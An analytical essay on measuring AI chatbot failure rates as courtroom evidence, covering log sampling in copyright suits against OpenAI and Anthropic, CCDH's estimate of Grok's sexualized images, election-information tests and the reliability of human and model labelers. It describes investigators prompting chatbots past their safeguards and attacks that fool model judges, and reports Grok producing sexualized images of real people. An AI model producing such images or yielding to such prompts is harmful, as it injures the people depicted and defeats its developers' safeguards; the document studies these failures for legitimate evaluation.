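Suppose the original selection was random and the 1.7 million replaced conversations were ten times as likely as the rest to contain a reproduced article. This is an assumption, but someone who has just used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the conversation. If the rate among the other conversations was 1.2 per million, the original 20 million would have contained about 43 reproductions instead of 24, a rate of 2.1 per million, which is above the top of the interval. A sample of 120 million with the same flaw would probably yield about 144 reproductions and a narrower interval, 1.0 to 1.4 per million, that would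 still exclude 2.1.

The size of the error depends on how different the missing conversations were. If they were only twice as likely to contain a reproduction, the true rate would be 1.3 per million, and the replacements would hardly matter. The billions of conversations that OpenAI deleted before the sample was chosen could matter more, because they may be a larger share of the total. That share is redacted in the public version of the motion.

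If the missing conversations differed from the rest only in their use of web retrieval, an analyst could correct the bias by giving more weight to the remaining conversations that used it, provided that OpenAI's records show how common such conversations were before any went missing. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as the user's reason for deleting a conversation.

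A better approach is to examine conversations before they are deleted. OpenAI keeps conversations marked for deletion in searchable form for 30 days, and a random sample from this window could show whether they contain more reproductions than the conversations the company retains. The court ordered OpenAI to carry out a sampling exercise on these tables, but the results are also blacked out. In a future case, the simplest precaution is to copy the selected conversations to secure storage on the day they are drawn, so that later deletions cannot affect them.

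The publishers' first request would stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. If they prove their allegations, it would be proportionate to stop the company from citing a rate calculated from the sample. The publishers want to keep using the sample to illustrate how ChatGPT works, which is reasonable because examples do not have to be representative, but OpenAI could use examples for the same reason. The request for a finding of "substantial and systematic" reproduction goes much further. The surviving logs suggest that verbatim copying was rare, and although their gaps justify doubt about that conclusion, they are not evidence that copying was common. A court could still make the finding as a penalty if it concluded that OpenAI had destroyed logs to keep them from the publishers, but this would settle the issue between the parties without measuring the failure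 rate.

### Three million images from Grok

Investigators can sample a system's outputs without a court order if the system publishes them. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, often to undress them. Grok posted the results publicly. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

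CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X from December 29 to January 8. With the help of an AI tool, it labeled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, and after a manual check it judged that 101 appeared to show children. Multiplying each share by the total gives estimates of about 3 million sexualized images and 23,000 images of children. If the labels are correct and the images are independent, the 95% intervals are 2.97 to 3.03 million and about 19,000 to 28,000. The second interval is wider relative to its estimate because it depends on only 101 images.

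The sample suited its purpose. It was random and came from a known total, and the researchers published the estimate within two weeks of the end of the period. OpenAI took much longer to hand over a usable set of logs. CCDH could also measure what had happened without requesting anything from xAI, Grok's developer.

The definition of a sexualized image causes more uncertainty than the sampling does. CCDH included photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear and did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualized. A separate New York Times estimate, published at about the same time, counted only sexualized images of women and found at least 1.8 million among 4.4 million images over nine days, or 41%. The two estimates differ by far more than their sampling errors, mainly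 because they measure different things.

The 65% also doesn't measure how often Grok failed when users asked for something improper, because Grok posted no image when it refused a request, and refusals are therefore missing from the denominator. The figure depends on what people requested during a craze as well as on what Grok would produce, so it would be a poor guide to Grok's behavior in an ordinary month. X restricted the feature to paying users on January 9, so later images came from a different group of people. The population also excluded images that users made privately in Grok's own app or on its website.

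The total may be the more useful result for a regulator, because thousands of sexualized images of children in 11 days would be unacceptable under almost any legal test, however many requests Grok refused. But to show what a safer design would have achieved, the regulator would need the prompts, including those Grok refused, and only the company has them.

### Privacy

Most chatbot conversations are private, and users often tell chatbots things they would not tell another person. Both copyright courts recognized this privacy interest but still allowed sampling. Van Keulen held that Claude's users kept their privacy interest even though Anthropic's terms said it might disclose their data. She let Anthropic conceal their identities, as long as it kept a key that could restore them if the publishers showed a need. In New York, Wang relied on the fact that identifying details would be removed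 and that a protective order limits who can see the logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein agreed, reasoning that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls the government had wiretapped.

OpenAI had argued that the disclosure was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that at least 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant to their claims. Two days earlier, the publishers had dismissed the company's concern for privacy as a pretext in their own letter (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

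Conversations without a reproduction are needed to calculate the failure rate because they count toward its denominator, though the objection to handing over irrelevant conversations has some force as a matter of privacy. If OpenAI handed over only the relevant ones, the publishers would have to trust that the company's search had found them all. As a compromise, a neutral expert could search the full sample inside the company's systems, release only the counts and the relevant conversations, and check a random selection of the rest for missed cases.

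Working inside a company's systems can also lead to disputes. The publishers had to examine OpenAI's training data on machines OpenAI controlled, and they say its engineers erased their programs and search results from one of those machines in November 2024. OpenAI replies that the Times had requested the change that caused this and that no actual data was lost. A court-appointed expert would at least not have to negotiate with an opponent over every piece of software.

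Removing personal details can also remove evidence. Redacting a publisher's name makes its articles harder to find, and the problem would be worse in a case about safety. Whether a reply was dangerous may depend on the user's age, a medical condition or the name of a drug, and an automatic tool might delete all of these as private. Replacing "I'm 14" with a marker that means "under 16" would protect the user almost as well as deleting it, and would keep the information needed to judge the reply.

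### When the harm is in the whole conversation

Copied lyrics and news articles are unusually easy to find in logs because there is an original to compare the output with, and a single output is often enough to prove the copying. Safety failures are harder to isolate because whether an output is harmful can depend on the conversation. "You're right, it's time" may be lethal in a conversation about suicide but is harmless in one about going to bed.

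The unit of sampling therefore matters more. Anthropic produced separate pairs of prompts and outputs, which suited a claim about lyrics but would break a long conversation into fragments. Google says that Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A random sample of single replies to him might include several of those referrals but miss how the relationship developed over weeks. OpenAI produced whole conversations, which would be better evidence of this kind of harm. They are also more intrusive, as the company pointed out when it tried to distinguish its case from Anthropic's.

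Drawing single exchanges at random and then reading the conversations they came from would combine the two approaches, but it selects long conversations too often, because a conversation with 200 exchanges has 200 chances to enter the sample. Suppose that 1% of conversations have 200 exchanges and the rest have four. About a third of the exchanges drawn will come from the long conversations. If 1 in 100 of the long conversations turns harmful and none of the short ones do, the true rate is 1 in 10,000 conversations, but the rate in the sample will be about 1 in 300. Weighting each sampled conversation by one divided by its number of exchanges corrects the error, and drawing whole conversations at random avoids it.

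Even a whole conversation may be too small a unit, because some chatbots remember earlier conversations and a user's dependence on a chatbot can build up over months. To measure how many people this affects, the investigator should sample users and read each person's history for a fixed period. This is the most intrusive design, and it requires a code that links each user's conversations, like the one van Keulen allowed. Deletion also does more damage under this design, because losing one important conversation can make a harmful history look harmless.

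The sample would also have to be very large. If 1 user in 10,000 has a harmful history, the precision that van Keulen ordered would require about 3 million histories, far more than people could read. A program would have to label most of them, and it would make some errors. Stratified sampling could reduce the work if the company already flags conversations about self-harm. The investigator would draw most of the sample from flagged users and a smaller random sample from everyone else, to account for cases the flags might miss.

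## Tests with prompts written by investigators

Investigators who write their own prompts do not have to search millions of conversations for the few that matter. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About 0.01% of the American conversations, at most about 25, asked whom or what to vote for. An investigator could send Claude 25 such requests in an afternoon, then repeat them with a different age or home state for the user, or send them to a competing chatbot.

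Such a test shows how a system behaves under conditions the investigator chose. On its own it cannot show how often users encounter a failure it finds, because that also depends on how often they send such prompts. In the same week, about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer version, were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If Claude made an error in one in ten of these conversations on both occasions, the share of all American conversations containing such an error would have risen from about 0.05% to more than 0.5% with no change in Claude.

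### Ordinary, random and adversarial prompts

Ordinary prompts are those a typical user might send. The best source for them is real conversations, but investigators without access to logs use substitutes such as popular web searches. Investigators choose random prompts by chance from a defined list, so they can extrapolate the results to the whole list but not beyond it. Adversarial prompts are attempts to get past a system's safeguards. A successful one proves that the safeguards can fail, but it is weak evidence of how the system responds to users who are not trying to defeat them.

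An investigator who draws at random from a list of adversarial prompts gets a sound estimate of the failure rate for that list, but that rate may be very different from the rate in ordinary use. A test that uses ordinary wording can also be unfair, because the investigator can choose everyday questions that they already know the chatbot gets wrong.

A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot would help someone build a weapon will learn little from ordinary questions, because the users who matter are those determined to get that help. But most people whom a chatbot encourages to harm themselves were probably not trying to defeat its safeguards. A claimant who proves such a failure only with adversarial prompts invites the reply that GM made about overloaded trucks, that the product failed because it was misused.

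### Testing OpenAI's models for copied articles

In the news publishers' suit against OpenAI, both sides searched the logs and also ran tests. PPC Land reports the results as OpenAI presented them in its September 2026 brief.

| Test | Size | Works tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, random works | More than 68,000 outputs | 710 | No reproduction |
| OpenAI, adversarial prompts | More than 9,400 prompts | 19, one from each of 19 outlets | On average, 2.3% of the works' content |
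| Publishers | More than 250 million prompts | The works in the suit | Partial reproduction of under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of the content of those |

The strength of OpenAI's random test depends on whether the unit is an output or a work. If the 68,000 outputs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.004%. They were not independent, because each work accounted for about 96 of them, and a model that has not memorized an article will not reproduce it however often someone asks. If the unit is a work, the upper limit is 3/710, or about 0.4% of works. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so the test cannot rule out that the same prompts would make the model reproduce about 45,000 of them.

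The limit is even looser for works in the training data. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts claim that it trained on only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works. If so, a random sample of 710 would include about 414 works from the training data and 296 that the model could not have memorized. Finding no reproductions among the 414 gives an upper limit of about 0.7%.

The adversarial test used about 500 prompts per work but only 19 works. An average of 2.3% could mean that the outputs reproduced a sentence or two of every article. It could also mean that they reproduced 44% of one article and none of the other 18, which would be a much more serious finding for that article's owner. The test also used one work per outlet, so The New York Times, which owns more than half of the works in the suit, had the same weight as a local newspaper.

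The publishers' result and OpenAI's random test differ by too much for chance to explain. If OpenAI's prompts could reproduce close to 2.6% of works, a random sample of 710 would have contained about 18 of them, and the probability of finding none would be less than 1 in 100 million. The difference must come from the prompts, the models, the settings or what each side counted as reproduction. OpenAI points out that the publishers' experts used models it never released and settings that only developers can reach. This is a strong objection to using the result as evidence of what ChatGPT's users receive, but a weaker one to a claim that a model contains copies of articles, provided that the experts tested the model in question.

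### Successes without attempts

Suppose an investigator presents 50 conversations in which a chatbot gave a harmful answer. The failure rate for the prompts tested is 100% if the investigator ran 50 conversations in total, and 0.1% if they ran 50,000. The rate therefore cannot be calculated without knowing the total.

In early 2025 a judge dismissed claims by music publishers that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that it was not enough to allege that unidentified users "might" ask for lyrics. The publishers also appeared to accept that they or their investigators, not real users, had written at least some of the prompts in their examples. They amended the claims, which survived a second motion to dismiss in October 2025, according to a later Loeb & Loeb update. By then the two sides were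 fighting over the investigators' unsuccessful prompts.

Anthropic asked for every prompt the publishers had sent, along with the account, temperature, date and time, and any system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message). It argued that lyrics were not easy to obtain if each success had taken hundreds of attempts. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused the request. She treated the failed prompts and their settings as attorney work product, which is material prepared for a lawsuit that the other side normally cannot see. She agreed with *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), in which another judge reasoned that prompts written by lawyers reveal the lawyers' thinking. The publishers had waived this protection for the nearly 5,000 prompts and outputs they relied on. Because it was not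 yet clear how they would try to prove that infringement was easy or massive, van Keulen left Anthropic free to ask again for specific facts.

By October it was clearer that the publishers would argue that Claude's safeguards did not work, partly because their own investigators had obtained lyrics in spite of them. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes van Keulen's response that Anthropic "must in fairness" be able to show how many times its safeguards had not failed. She ordered the publishers to disclose three numbers about their own prompts in the random sample of 5 million Claude records: the total, how many had produced lyrics, and how many had triggered the safeguards or otherwise produced none. She did not make them reveal their usernames, because Anthropic could have used those to look up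 the prompts.

Anthropic then asked for the same three numbers for a separate set of about 15,000 records, which it had found by searching for the titles and lyrics of the songs in the suit. The publishers objected that these records were not a random sample and that the numbers could be misleading. The objection was fair, but the publishers intended to use records from this set as examples of infringement by real users, so Anthropic's request to know how many came from investigators was reasonable. Van Keulen granted the request but barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about the numbers in depositions, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic*.

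Her order of December 18, 2025, went further. The publishers now planned to call witnesses who would testify that, after Anthropic added safeguards, they had obtained lyrics with prompts that "anyone could do". eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) explains that van Keulen thought this testimony raised questions about how the successful prompts differed from the unsuccessful ones, whether the witnesses had tried to defeat the safeguards, and whether ordinary users would write such prompts. Anthropic needed the answers to cross-examine the witnesses properly.

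Van Keulen therefore ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, from the tests that investigators and client witnesses ran after the suit began. The order covers prompts that lawyers drafted and gave them to use, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision*, but the lawyers' other prompts remain protected. The publishers would use the tests from before the suit mainly to show how easy Claude was to use and that any infringement was willful. For those tests, Anthropic gets only counts of positive results, disputed results (such as lyrics that Claude may have made up), triggered safeguards and other harmless outputs. Van Keulen reasoned that because the publishers were relying on their successes, Anthropic could find out the "denominator", meaning the total number of attempts.

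Reporting the number of attempts along with the successes is much better than reporting successes alone, but it can still mislead, because investigators usually revise a prompt until it works. Suppose 990 early attempts fail and the final wording then succeeds ten times out of ten. The developer will quote the overall success rate of 1%, and the claimant will quote the final prompt's rate of 100%. Both are correct, and readers need the full sequence of prompts to see why they differ and whether the final wording is something a user would write. The December order was therefore right to require the prompts themselves for the tests that witnesses will describe to a jury.

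Claimants may worry that this kind of disclosure will expose their lawyers' strategy. To reduce the risk, the lawyers can explore prompts in private and leave the proof to an independent expert, who then fixes a list of prompts and a number of runs, carries out the test once and reports every result. The lawyers' exploration will still influence which prompts go on the list, so the failure rate applies only to those prompts unless the expert draws them at random from users' real prompts.

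In the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Getty complained that the image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures bearing Getty's watermarks. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, the court recognized that an investigator's results and real users' results differ in their value as evidence. Getty won only limited findings of trademark infringement, about older versions of the model. Investigators' prompts may be contrived. For example, a prompt that repeats a photograph's caption word for word may be good evidence of what a model learned but weak evidence of what its customers see.

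To help a court decide whether test prompts are contrived, an expert could mix them with randomly selected real prompts from the logs and ask reviewers to pick out the test prompts. If the reviewers do no better than guessing, the objection that the test prompts are contrived is much weaker.

### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Before the 2026 midterm elections, a nonprofit tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, on questions that voters ask. According to Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, the researchers took their prompts word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions. The questions covered 63 close races, and the researchers had collected 151,872 answers by late October. In a sample from that month, 13.9% of answers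 about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's voting answers had such errors, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

The autocomplete suggestions are a sensible source of ordinary prompts for an outsider, but people often write more to a chatbot than they type into a search box. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that election procedures differ by state and often by county, so a longer prompt that names the county may get a better answer than one that does not. The 13.9% is also an average over seven products, so proving a defect in any one of them, such as Copilot, would require that product's own rate.

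Anthropic objected to the test, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers on the developer and web interfaces and found them similar.

The objection is serious in principle, because a consumer app and a developer interface can run the same model and still be different systems. The app may add standing instructions, filters, web search and a memory of earlier conversations. A test through the developer interface could overstate the app's failure rate if the interface lacks one of the app's filters, or understate it if the app's instructions cause the failure.

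The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on how many answers it compared. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the developer interface and 20% of the time on the web, an investigator would need about 180 independent answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 from each, the chance would be only about 20%, so failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that the two were comparable.

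Anthropic could settle the question more easily than anyone else, since it knows which safeguards each interface has and can run the same prompts through both. A company that says only that safeguards "may" have been inactive is like the employers in *Bazemore*, who listed other influences on pay without showing that these explained the gap. The developer interface also matters in its own right, because other businesses build products on it and their customers receive its output.

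In a separate test, NPR asked five chatbots for advice in the roles of three imaginary New York voters. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts all except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI said that an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) similarly says it is unclear how often real voters encounter such answers.

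OpenAI is right that NPR's test gives no failure rate for ordinary use, and Anthropic's figure of 0.01% suggests that few people ask. But some claims can be proved without a failure rate. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time". If a company promised its customers that its rule would work every time, a handful of conversations would prove that it had broken the promise. Proving that this affected many voters would still require the logs.

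Other tests of the same subject produced very different numbers. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit's researchers found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers across all their questions. The two tests used different questions, different products and perhaps different definitions of an error, and Forum AI published its results five months earlier. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI, found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. A litigant who quotes only one of these figures as the error rate for election questions leaves out most of what the court needs to know.

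### What to record

An opponent can check a test only if the investigator has recorded exactly what they tested and how. The record should contain six things:

- *The model version.* A product name such as ChatGPT covers many models, and the company may switch users from one to another without telling them. An investigator who cannot see the version should save whatever the service displays and ask the company to identify the rest.
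- *The hidden instructions.* Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. The system could therefore behave differently after the update even if the model had not changed. Outsiders usually cannot read such instructions in a consumer app, so a court may have to order the company to produce the ones in force at the time.
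- *The settings.* These include the temperature, web search, the type of account and the stated age of the user.
- *The memory and the conversation so far.* In The Volokh Conspiracy's *LLM AIs as Tools for Empirical Textualism*, legal scholars describe asking ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. It answered that it can. They told it that this was incorrect and asked again, and it answered that it typically does not. Each draw should start in a fresh conversation with memory off, unless the investigator is testing the effect of a long conversation.
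- *The date and time.* *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tracked models' answers through the campaign. Fortune (2025) reports that after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent". The researchers caution that news events did not necessarily cause such shifts, but a test from June would have given a different result from one in August.
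- *Every attempt.* The same scholars put the trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It said yes 68 times, no 18 times, and 14 times that it could be landscaping under certain conditions. Someone who wanted a no would have needed five or six attempts on average, and could then have presented it as ChatGPT's answer.

Investigators also need to check whether a failure depends on the wording of the prompt. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites a criticism that language models' legal judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing". In the paper's own experiment, models had to predict terms removed from contracts, and the paper reports that different models with varied prompts kept giving the same answer. An investigator can use the same check for a safety failure by writing each question in several ways. A failure that appears under only one wording may still be a defect,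 but the claimant should not describe it as a failure on the whole topic.

Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that the parties to a contract could agree in advance which model a court should consult in a dispute. A regulator and a developer could similarly agree on the version, interface and settings to test before either side knows the results. The developer would then find it much harder to argue that the regulator had tested the wrong system.

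### Models that no longer exist

No one can repeat a test after the developer has retired the model, even with a perfect record. Lawsuits take years and chatbot versions often last only months, so the version that harmed the claimant may be gone by the time an expert begins work. Testing its successor is a poor substitute. If the successor passes, that does not show the old version was safe, because the developer may have fixed the defect. If it fails, the claimant has some evidence that the old version failed too, but the developer can reply that a later change introduced the problem.

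In July 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million Claude prompts and outputs for litigation over song lyrics, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). An expert can sample such records to estimate how often a failure occurred, but finding out what Claude would have said if the user had been younger, or if a certain safeguard had been switched on, requires new outputs from the old model.

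To keep new sampling possible, a court would have to order the developer to preserve the model's weights (the numbers the developer sets in training), along with the standing instructions, the filters and the software that ran them. The developer could keep all of this on its own machines and let a neutral expert submit prompts, so the claimant would never hold a copy. These steps still would not restore the original conditions for a chatbot that searches the web. A model from October 2026 that looks up a registration deadline today will find today's web pages, unless someone saved the old ones.

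A claimant or regulator should therefore test as soon as a complaint arrives, before asking the company for anything. Consumer accounts are cheap and require no court order, and the developer has not yet had a reason to change the system. Three hundred different prompts with complete records from the week of the injury may be worth more than 30,000 sent to a later version, because they are the only samples anyone will ever get from the system the claimant used.

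## Errors in labelling outputs, and when courts admit the measurement

A person or a program must label each saved output harmful or harmless before anyone can calculate a failure rate. Wrong labels make little difference when failures are common, but they can easily outnumber the failures when failures are rare.

### What counts as a failure

The two estimates for Grok's sexualized images, 65% and 41%, differed mainly because the researchers counted different things. Copyright cases have the same problem. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) defines regurgitation as the reproduction of training data "word for word or nearly so", but this definition sets no threshold for "nearly". Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that, at a hearing in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the judge said she could not get clear answers about which categories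 of outputs were at issue.

It is harder still to say when the model itself contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find one only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright suits.) An expert who applied this test would have to decide how many attempts extraction can take and still be straightforward. A chapter that the model reproduces once in ten draws probably meets the test, and one that it reproduces once in ten million probably doesn't. Two experts who set the cutoff at different points between those rates will report different numbers of copied works from the same draws.

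In a safety case, "encourages self-harm" is too vague a definition. Reviewers need to know how to label a reply that describes a method to someone who claims to be writing a novel, or one that sympathizes with a suicidal user but doesn't suggest help. They also need to know how much of the conversation to read. Some labels require training, since few people other than doctors and pharmacists can recognize a wrong drug dose. The investigator should write the definition before seeing the outputs, or they may be tempted to choose one that produces a more favorable result. If the parties can't agree on a definition, each can apply its own to the same outputs, so the court can see how much of their dispute comes from the definitions.

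### Agreement between reviewers

Even with a written definition, reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 outputs and each marks 20 as harmful, with only 10 in common. Although they agree on 980 outputs, or 98%, the failure rate is 1% if both must consider an output harmful and 3% if one is enough.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. It is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if each reviewer had assigned the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here C is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608)/0.0392, or about 0.49. An expert who reports only the 98% agreement is hiding a serious problem, because the reviewers achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

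A third reviewer can settle the disputed outputs, but the expert should still report how often the first two disagreed. High agreement does not prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers without medical training may agree that a dangerous dose is safe.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that a labeler marks as harmful. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that the labeler marks as harmless. If the true failure rate is p, the labeler will mark as harmful a share

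q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

of all outputs. The first part consists of real failures and the second of false flags. Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 1.0% of outputs as harmful. The true rate is then (0.010 + 0.995 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.005/0.895, or about 0.56%. Of every 10,000 outputs, the program flags 100, but only about 50 of those are harmful, and it misses about 6 other harmful outputs. If the acceptable rate were 0.8%, the correction would change the result of the case.

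The corrected rate depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity, as these figures for the same observed rate of 1.0% show:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 0.56% |
| 70% | 99.5% | 0.72% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1.00% |

The expert therefore has to know the specificity very precisely. If the program wrongly flagged 2 of 400 outputs that reviewers had found harmless, its estimated specificity would be 99.5%, but the 95% interval for its false-flag rate would run from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to just over 1%. With 20 false flags among 4,000 harmless outputs, the range for the corrected failure rate would narrow to about 0.26% to 0.77%, not counting uncertainty about the sensitivity.

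The correction also treats the reviewers' labels as correct. If reviewers mislabel some outputs, some of the program's apparent errors are actually the reviewers' errors.

### Five thousand false flags

The problem is worst in a sample like the 5 million Claude records, where the court expected about 300 relevant ones. A program with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would find 270 of the 300. It would also wrongly flag about 5,000 (0.1%) of the other 4,999,700. Only about one flag in 20 would be correct, and the uncorrected rate would be nearly 18 times the true rate.

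Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. This program labels 99.9% of the records correctly, but a program that labelled every record irrelevant would be correct for 99.994% of them and find none of the relevant ones.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can't make the estimate reliable, because no realistic validation study could detect a difference of 0.01 percentage points in specificity. If the true specificity were 99.89% instead of 99.9%, the program would flag about 500 more irrelevant records, and the formula would give about 860 relevant records instead of 300. If it were 99.91%, the formula would give a negative number.

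People have to check the flags instead. Reading all 5,270 at a minute each would take about 88 hours, which is practical in a large lawsuit, and would identify the 270 genuine ones. Reading a random 500 would take less time but be less precise. It should turn up about 26 genuine flags, which implies a total of between about 180 and 400. Reviewers should see some unflagged records mixed in, without knowing which are which, because a reviewer who knows that a program flagged a record is likely to look for a reason to agree.

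Finding out what the program missed is much harder. The 30 missed records are scattered among nearly 5 million, so a random sample of 5,000 unflagged records will almost certainly contain none. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with as many as 3,000 missed records. Most programs score each record, so reviewers can concentrate on unflagged records just below the cutoff and take a smaller random sample from the rest. The investigator can also lower the cutoff. If that raised sensitivity to 99% and cut specificity to 99%, the program would miss 3 records, but reviewers would have about 50,000 flags to read.

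Another approach is to plant known failures among the records and count how many the program flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from about 85% to 94%. Dividing the 270 confirmed failures by those limits gives a total of roughly 290 to 320. The estimate depends on the planted failures being typical, and failures an investigator already knows about are probably easier to recognize than ones nobody has noticed.

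### Language models as judges

Another language model is now often used to label outputs that take some understanding to label. The investigator gives this model judge an output and a written definition and asks for a label.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. Labeling harm in the outputs of a system under attack has proved harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,642 human-verified labels on outputs from adversarial tests and found that the judges often performed close to chance. Many attacks appeared more successful than they were because they exploited the judge's weaknesses rather than producing harmful text. An investigator who keeps revising a prompt until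 a model judge reports a failure runs the same risk, since the search finds prompts that fool the judge as well as prompts that make the chatbot fail.

The style of the outputs can also distort a judge's results. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changing it could raise the rate of missed failures by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A drop in sensitivity from 90% to 66% would cut the 270 detected failures to 198 with no change in how the chatbot behaves. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), apologetic wording alone could skew judges' preferences between outputs by up to 98%. Combining several models into a panel reduced the effect but did not remove it. This is a particular danger for a claimant who wants to show that a safer design was available, because a design that apologizes more may look safer than it is.

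A model judge can also be biased toward models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model, as *Preference Leakage* (2025) found. An expert should therefore avoid judging a company's chatbot with a model from the same family, or at least repeat the labeling with an unrelated one.

Models have improved since most of these experiments, and a current model judge may do considerably better, but a court can't assume this. It needs the sensitivity and specificity of the model judge the expert used, measured with the same instructions and on the same kind of output.

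### A few human labels and many automated ones

Human labels are more trustworthy than a model judge's, which are biased, but they cost more, so several methods combine the two. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a set of human labels, uses these estimates to correct the failure rate, and widens the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty in both steps.

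Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The model judge labels every output, people label a random sample of them, and the average difference between their labels and the judge's on that sample corrects the judge's overall rate. For example, the judge labels 100,000 outputs and flags 1.0% of them. People label a random 2,000 and find 11 harmful. The judge flagged 20 of the same 2,000, including 10 of the 11, so it overstated the rate by 9/2,000, or 0.45 percentage points. Subtracting this from 1.0% gives a corrected rate of 0.55%.

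That is the same rate the human labels alone give (11/2,000), and the basic method does not narrow the interval. The judge's labels differed from the human labels 11 times, as often as the chatbot failed, so the judge's errors add as much noise as its labels remove. A refined version gives the judge's labels less weight, about half in this case. This narrows the 95% interval from 0.23%–0.87% to about 0.31%–0.79%, the precision that about 3,600 human labels would have given.

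Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Dangerous failures are usually rare enough for this limit to apply. If a chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations, even a judge that errs only once in 1,000 is less accurate than the chatbot. Investigators can still use such a judge to decide which conversations people should read first.

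### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

In American federal courts, an expert may testify to a jury about a failure rate only if the testimony satisfies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The expert must be qualified, and the testimony must help the jury or judge, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. An amendment effective December 1, 2023, made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that these conditions are more likely than not met. The drafters were responding to courts that had wrongly left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the methods reliably.

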